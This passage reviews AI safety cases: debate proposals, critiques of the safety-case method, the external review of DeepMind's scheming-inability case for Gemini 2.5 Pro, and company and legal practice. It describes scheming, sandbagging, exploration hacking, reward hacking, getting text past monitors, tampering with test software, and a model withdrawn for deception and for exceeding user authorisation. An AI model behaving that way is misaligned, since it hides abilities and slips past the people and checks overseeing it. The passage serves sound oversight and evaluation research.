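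The main objection to the sketch is that a theorem about the best way to play does not show that training will produce a system that plays that way. A system might avoid trying certain strong arguments so that training never rewards them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and say they do not know how to rule it out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) goes further, arguing that learning should be at the centre of research on overseeing AI systems more capable than their judges.

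Buhl and colleagues reply that asking whether a system could have scored higher is easier than asking whether it is secretly plotting, because the score is well defined. For example, developers could stop training Alice and train only Bob. If Alice's score stays about the same, she was probably not holding back. Li and colleagues also help by proposing rules under which honest play is best for each side whatever the other does, which they expect to make training more stable. Neither reply deals with judges who make the same mistake every time, or with a debater who uses a word in two senses in different branches. Buhl and colleagues list the second problem, which is the fault in the Desert Bank argument.

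They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The sketch has been useful mainly for identifying which research is missing.

### Starting from the whole system

Safety engineers have made their own proposals, which start from the setting instead of the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and colleagues at York, calls for arguments that are balanced, integrated and grounded. Habli and colleagues want one case to cover the AI model, the system around it and the people it affects, and to keep established practices such as tracing each requirement to a hazard. The approach applies to both narrow medical devices and general-purpose models.

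Bloomfield and Rushby argued in a 2024 paper on assuring AI systems that people must understand a critical component almost completely before relying on it, and that nobody can understand a neural network that well. They would therefore trust the learned component as little as possible and have simpler systems guard it. Goemans and colleagues also describe this view. The limit on the pump's dose is such a guard, and it lets the makers argue that the patient is safe from overdose even if the network is badly wrong.

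The two proposals can work together, since a case for the whole system could include a guard, but a guard simple enough to understand is hard to find. A self-driving car's guard has to recognise other vehicles, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept takes machine learning. For a chatbot, no simple program can reliably tell whether an answer would help an attacker. A guard is the better choice wherever a simple limit on the output prevents the harm, but the safety case still needs an argument about the model itself when no such limit exists.

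### Whether AI safety cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They mainly object that most of the proposals argue only that a finished system is safe to release. They say that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds at it are one part of the argument. They think an AI developer should similarly have to explain its choice of training data, training methods and plans for the system after release.

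Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards weak. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe by its size, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Engineers would treat a badly specified goal as a hazard, but Feakins and colleagues ask whether it becomes one only when the damage could reach that scale, and who decides. Their own example, in GSN, covers two hazards: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that can help people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, the argument covers controls during development, at release and afterwards.

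The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise had mentioned these points. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers should begin the case when planning a training run, use it to choose safeguards, and update it after release. Goemans and colleagues stated that decisions before release also matter, though their cyber template does not cover them. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this but consider the treatment too brief. The cyber template supports their criticism, since almost all the evidence for its main branch comes from tests of a finished model.

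The comparison with aircraft is limited, however, because an engineer can often calculate how a thicker blade will behave. An AI developer cannot calculate what removing certain documents from the training data will leave a model unable to do, so someone still has to test the model. Evidence from development can reduce the number of hazards and give reviewers a second reason for confidence, but it cannot replace trustworthy tests. The GSN example also covers only two of the many possible hazards it mentions, so it cannot on its own support its top goal, that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact.

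In a 2025 essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. His concern about reasoning resembles Leveson's objection about confirmation bias.

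Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, from the start of development, and that safety engineers have long criticised cases that merely confirm a decision. But the Nimrod's safety case came from a field that already had these principles. Under the British defence guidance, the conclusion of a safety case can be that a system is not safe enough, but a company that needs a favourable case to release a product has a strong reason to avoid that conclusion. A risk report can be complete even if the risk it describes is high.

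Greenblatt's proposal would remove some of that pressure, but companies would still need to argue for their conclusions. If a company reports a model's score on 50 hacking puzzles and concludes that the risk is low, readers still need to know why the puzzles resemble real attacks and whether the model performed as well as it could. The company could answer those questions in its risk report with the side-claims from the cyber template, then state whatever level of risk the evidence supports.

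## Published AI safety cases and their reviews

Most AI safety cases described so far are templates or sketches, but Google DeepMind published one about a real model in May 2025. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In April 2026, an outside team, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, published a detailed critique, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

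### DeepMind's argument in logic

Barrett and colleagues describe the case as depending on two abilities. *Stealth* is the ability to act against the overseers' wishes without their noticing. *Situational awareness* is the ability to know and use relevant facts about oneself and one's surroundings, and to look for more. DeepMind claims that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. It also claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

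Three letters are enough to write this down:

- H: the model could cause severe harm by scheming in its deployment.
- T: the model has top human-level stealth.
- A: the model has basic situational awareness.

With ∨ for "or", the premises are:

- **P1.** H → (T ∧ A). Severe harm requires both abilities.
- **P2.** ¬T ∨ ¬A. The model lacks at least one.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | Suppose that the model could cause severe harm |
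| 2 | T ∧ A | P1 and line 1 |
| 3 | ¬(T ∧ A) | P2, reworded |
| 4 | ¬H | Supposing H led to a contradiction between lines 2 and 3 |

The proof is correct, so all the doubt is in the two premises and in the steps from evidence to them.

P1 combines two premises, H → T and H → A, which gives the case two legs:

| Leg | Premise about harm | Premise about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | H → T | ¬T |
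| Awareness | H → A | ¬A |

Either leg of the argument would establish the conclusion on its own, so a critic has to refute both. Google used only the second leg when it summarised its tests in the model's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), attributing the low risk of severe harm to the model's limited situational awareness.

Two legs of an argument offer less protection if one fault could undermine both, as with the pump's bench trials and optical analysis. Both of DeepMind's legs rely on tests, so a model that deliberately underperformed (sandbagged) could make both sets of results unreliable.

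The premises have different kinds of support. DeepMind supports H → T by comparing the model to an employee. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It cites expert consensus for H → A. The evidence for ¬T and ¬A comes from tests, and both need the further premise that a model which does badly on the tests also lacks the ability in real use.

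### What the tests found

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the two stealth tests that Barrett and colleagues consider most informative, which involved concealing what it had done and getting text past an automated monitor. It also did poorly on a long strategic task, but so would a model that was merely bad at planning. The reviewers think the results of the other two tests count slightly against DeepMind's claim. In one of these tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, though this may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth.

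The model also failed many of the tests of situational awareness. But nine of the 11 check whether it realises that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model with situational awareness could still fail them by giving up early or using its tools badly. Most of the tests also take place in a single session, so they would miss any awareness that builds up over many sessions.

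DeepMind acknowledged some of these limits. It had few human scores to compare with the model's and advised readers to take them "with a pinch of salt".

An outside group separately tested a preview version of the model for deception, scheming and sabotage. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model's ability to scheme was similar to other models', and it was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed. The group thought lesser problems were possible, such as *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

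### The review and the top claim

The six members of the review team each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had helped to develop. Some of them had not worked on safety cases before. DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that an AI model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers found almost every part of it underspecified:

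| Part of the claim | Problem |
|---|---|
| The model | It could mean only the language model, or also its tools, memory and monitors |
| The deployment | "Internal" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees |
| "Could not" | The paper's abstract is more cautious, with "almost certainly incapable" |
| "Severe harm" | The paper sets no threshold |
| "Even if it was misaligned" | The text argues only about scheming, which is one way a misaligned model could do harm |

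To continue, the reviewers had to choose their own threshold for severe harm: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also built their own model of the system, with 11 components. DeepMind's tests cover only one of these, the language model. The other components could supply what the language model lacks. For example, a model that cannot work out where it is running may be able to get that information from its instructions.

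DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers objected that AI companies are trying to improve their models' planning and awareness of their surroundings, because these abilities make the models more useful. The case therefore relies on the model lacking abilities that its developer is trying to create. The reviewers also wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

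They also found that the argument steps lacked side-claims. For instance, DeepMind attached its evidence directly to the claim that the tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming, without explaining why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues found the same fault in the template about cyberattacks.

Another complaint is about style more than logic. The CAE guidance discourages arguments in which either of two sub-claims is enough, and the reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities. The premises would then become:

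- **P1\*.** H → (T ∨ A). Severe harm requires at least one of the abilities.
- **P2\*.** ¬T ∧ ¬A. The model lacks both.

The conclusion still follows. P1\* is easier to defend than P1 because it allows for harm by a model that is stealthy but unaware, or aware but not stealthy. P2\* is harder to establish because one unconvincing set of tests is now enough to undermine it. The change makes sense if both halves of P1 are doubtful, as the reviewers believe, but it would not help with harm that requires neither ability.

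### Two accidents as counterexamples

DeepMind supports H → T partly by claiming that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues respond with two accidents in which a single bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone trying to hide it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

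CrowdStrike is a counterexample to the claim as DeepMind worded it, but Knight Capital is not, because its loss was less than half of the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' own definition. Neither accident refutes H → T itself, which is only about harm from scheming. But both weaken the support for it, because controls that miss an expensive mistake may also miss deliberate sabotage by someone of ordinary skill.

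The reviewers mention a more relevant case in passing: the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after one of its traders hid his positions. He acted deliberately and covertly, and the loss was far above the threshold. To keep its premise, DeepMind would have to argue that he was exceptionally stealthy or that the bank's oversight was unusually weak.

The support for H → A is also weaker than its label suggests. DeepMind cites two works as evidence of expert consensus. The reviewers agree that both works connect situational awareness with deliberate scheming, but neither establishes that "basic" awareness is the minimum needed for severe harm. One also describes alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

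### How much the test results support

For each claim, the reviewers then asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Confirmation |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on them | Moderate |
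| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails those tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The ratings are lowest for the step from test results to what the model could do in use, so both legs end in a weakly supported claim about the model.

The reviewers gave no numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two members who did this work said it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but the results were "not directly useful". This is a modest result for confirmation measures, especially since Bloomfield recommends them. It is also only one trial, on evidence that suited the measures badly.

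### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that DeepMind's case does not justify its conclusion. They do not claim that the model will cause severe harm.

The first counter-case is about the tests. DeepMind acknowledged that the model might have been sandbagging, but took no steps to rule this out. The problem is worst for the tests of situational awareness, because a model needs some awareness to know that it is being tested. A model could fail every test either because it has no situational awareness or because it has enough to hide it, so the results cannot distinguish between the two, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

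The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which testing from the outside cannot demonstrate. DeepMind set no target of its own, so nobody can say how much testing would have been enough.

The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who checks the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. AI systems can work faster than employees and produce more than anyone can review, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake. People who check AI output may also become tired or trust it too much. These objections affect only the stealth leg, because DeepMind does not use oversight to argue that severe harm requires situational awareness. The first counter-case is more serious because it affects both legs.

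The third is that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. Companies update their models often, so results for one version may not apply to the next. A model used inside the company might also be able to tamper with the software that tests it. The reviewers therefore want evidence that the company controls changes, protects its tests, employs competent safety staff and can resist commercial pressure. Feakins and colleagues similarly want AI safety cases to cover more than the finished model.

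### What the review itself shows

Four person-months is not much work for finding this many problems, but it is hard to tell how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. The reviewers later found that their notes from a first, unstructured reading already contained many of the concerns they went on to raise. They had studied the method the week before that reading, so it may have helped even then.

DeepMind calls its safety case an inability argument, but the case relies on human oversight. By Clymer and colleagues' definitions, an inability argument has to hold even without restrictions, so the stealth part of the case is partly a control argument. Readers who see "inability" may assume that the conclusion would still hold if the oversight changed.

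The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. The document released with the model cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the case was only research, its lack of a hazard log or an estimate of the remaining risk is less surprising. The reviewers praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field.

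Some of the same people later tried to use the case as part of a larger one in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Their example is an imagined company that wants an AI agent to write the software for its robots, which work alongside people. They withdrew the premise about oversight they had inherited from DeepMind and developed a separate argument about checking the code. They also point out that AI developers do not currently give customers safety cases for their models, although a company like this one would need one to write its own safety case.

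The same paper considers whether the person who approves a system understands its safety case, which is less certain now that AI can write convincing documents. It proposes that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The researchers have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

### Anthropic's risk reports

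Anthropic uses a different form. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes Anthropic's commitment to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has also published sabotage risk reports. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report in October 2025 and the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

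In its pilot report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. By contrast, DeepMind claimed that a model "could not" cause severe harm, and finding one credible route to such harm would refute that claim. The same finding might only raise Anthropic's estimate of the risk, and a reviewer would have to judge by how much. Anthropic's conclusion therefore reflects uncertainty more honestly but is harder to prove wrong, unless the company also says what evidence would change it.

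Barrett and colleagues describe METR's reviews as the closest work to their own, but say they had only limited contact with the developer, DeepMind. As a result, they spent much of their time reconstructing material that DeepMind had not published. With closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. They recommend that developers give trusted reviewers confidential access to material they cannot publish. However, a reviewer who depends on a company for access may have a reason not to offend it.

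### How companies use safety cases

OpenAI took up the term more formally in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which the company called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that AI safety cases could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

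OpenAI's initial guidelines are mainly a list of precautions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), they include checking the training data, keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor detects dangerous behaviour. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which a run cannot continue. This is relevant to the main weakness in DeepMind's case. The guidelines cover only training, not later use of a model inside or outside the company.

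In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the guidelines also call for recorded dissents, approval by senior leaders and an account of the remaining risks. A recorded dissent could serve the same purpose as a defeater if someone has to answer it. Mowshowitz thinks that following the whole list would be a great improvement but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The list has the same limitation as the aircraft software standard described earlier, which sets objectives without explaining why meeting them makes the software safe.

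OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the new procedures the company had in place by November. It says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI had tightened its safeguards after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It concluded that *sandboxing*, or running a model in an isolated environment, was not enough by itself to contain highly capable models. It still relies heavily on sandboxes during training, but now also monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses.

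OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. This shows that OpenAI will sometimes act on unfavourable test results, but not that a written safety case would have led to the same decision.

The September 2025 version of DeepMind's framework sets *critical capability levels* for misuse, AI research and misalignment. The company releases a model externally only after judging its abilities acceptable relative to these levels. If a model reaches an earlier warning threshold, company bodies review the response plan. The misalignment levels are only illustrative. Barrett and colleagues point out that the three categories leave out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also misaligned.

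### What the law requires

British nuclear operators have a legal duty to write safety cases, but companies that develop general-purpose AI models in Britain do not. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, reports that British regulators cannot test an AI system before release or block it if the risk is unacceptable. Developers work with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. Existing duties still apply when someone puts AI into a regulated system, so a nuclear operator that added a language model to a reactor's controls would have to cover it in the plant's safety case.

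In November 2026, another parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, proposed changing this in its report *Guardrails for Growth*. Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the ten gaps that the committee found. One is that companies are not required to have independently examined safety assessments before they deploy high-risk systems. The committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them.

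The committee's recommendations, none of which is law, include a new regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and prevent a release. Developers of high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give outside evaluators meaningful access. A significant change to a system, its safeguards or its use would trigger a new assessment. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, filling the gap that Barrett and colleagues found when DeepMind left "severe harm" undefined. Together these duties would come close to the goal-setting system that Britain uses for nuclear plants and oil platforms.

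California and the European Union regulate the largest AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A framework describes how a company will manage risk in general, whereas a safety case argues that a particular system is safe enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a safety case, because companies that sign it agree to justify why a model's remaining risks are acceptable. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the AI Act's own duties whether or not they sign.

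OpenAI explained in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) how it meets both sets of rules, and said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used only inside the company, where the risk is that they might get around human oversight. DeepMind's case addressed the same risk in the same setting.
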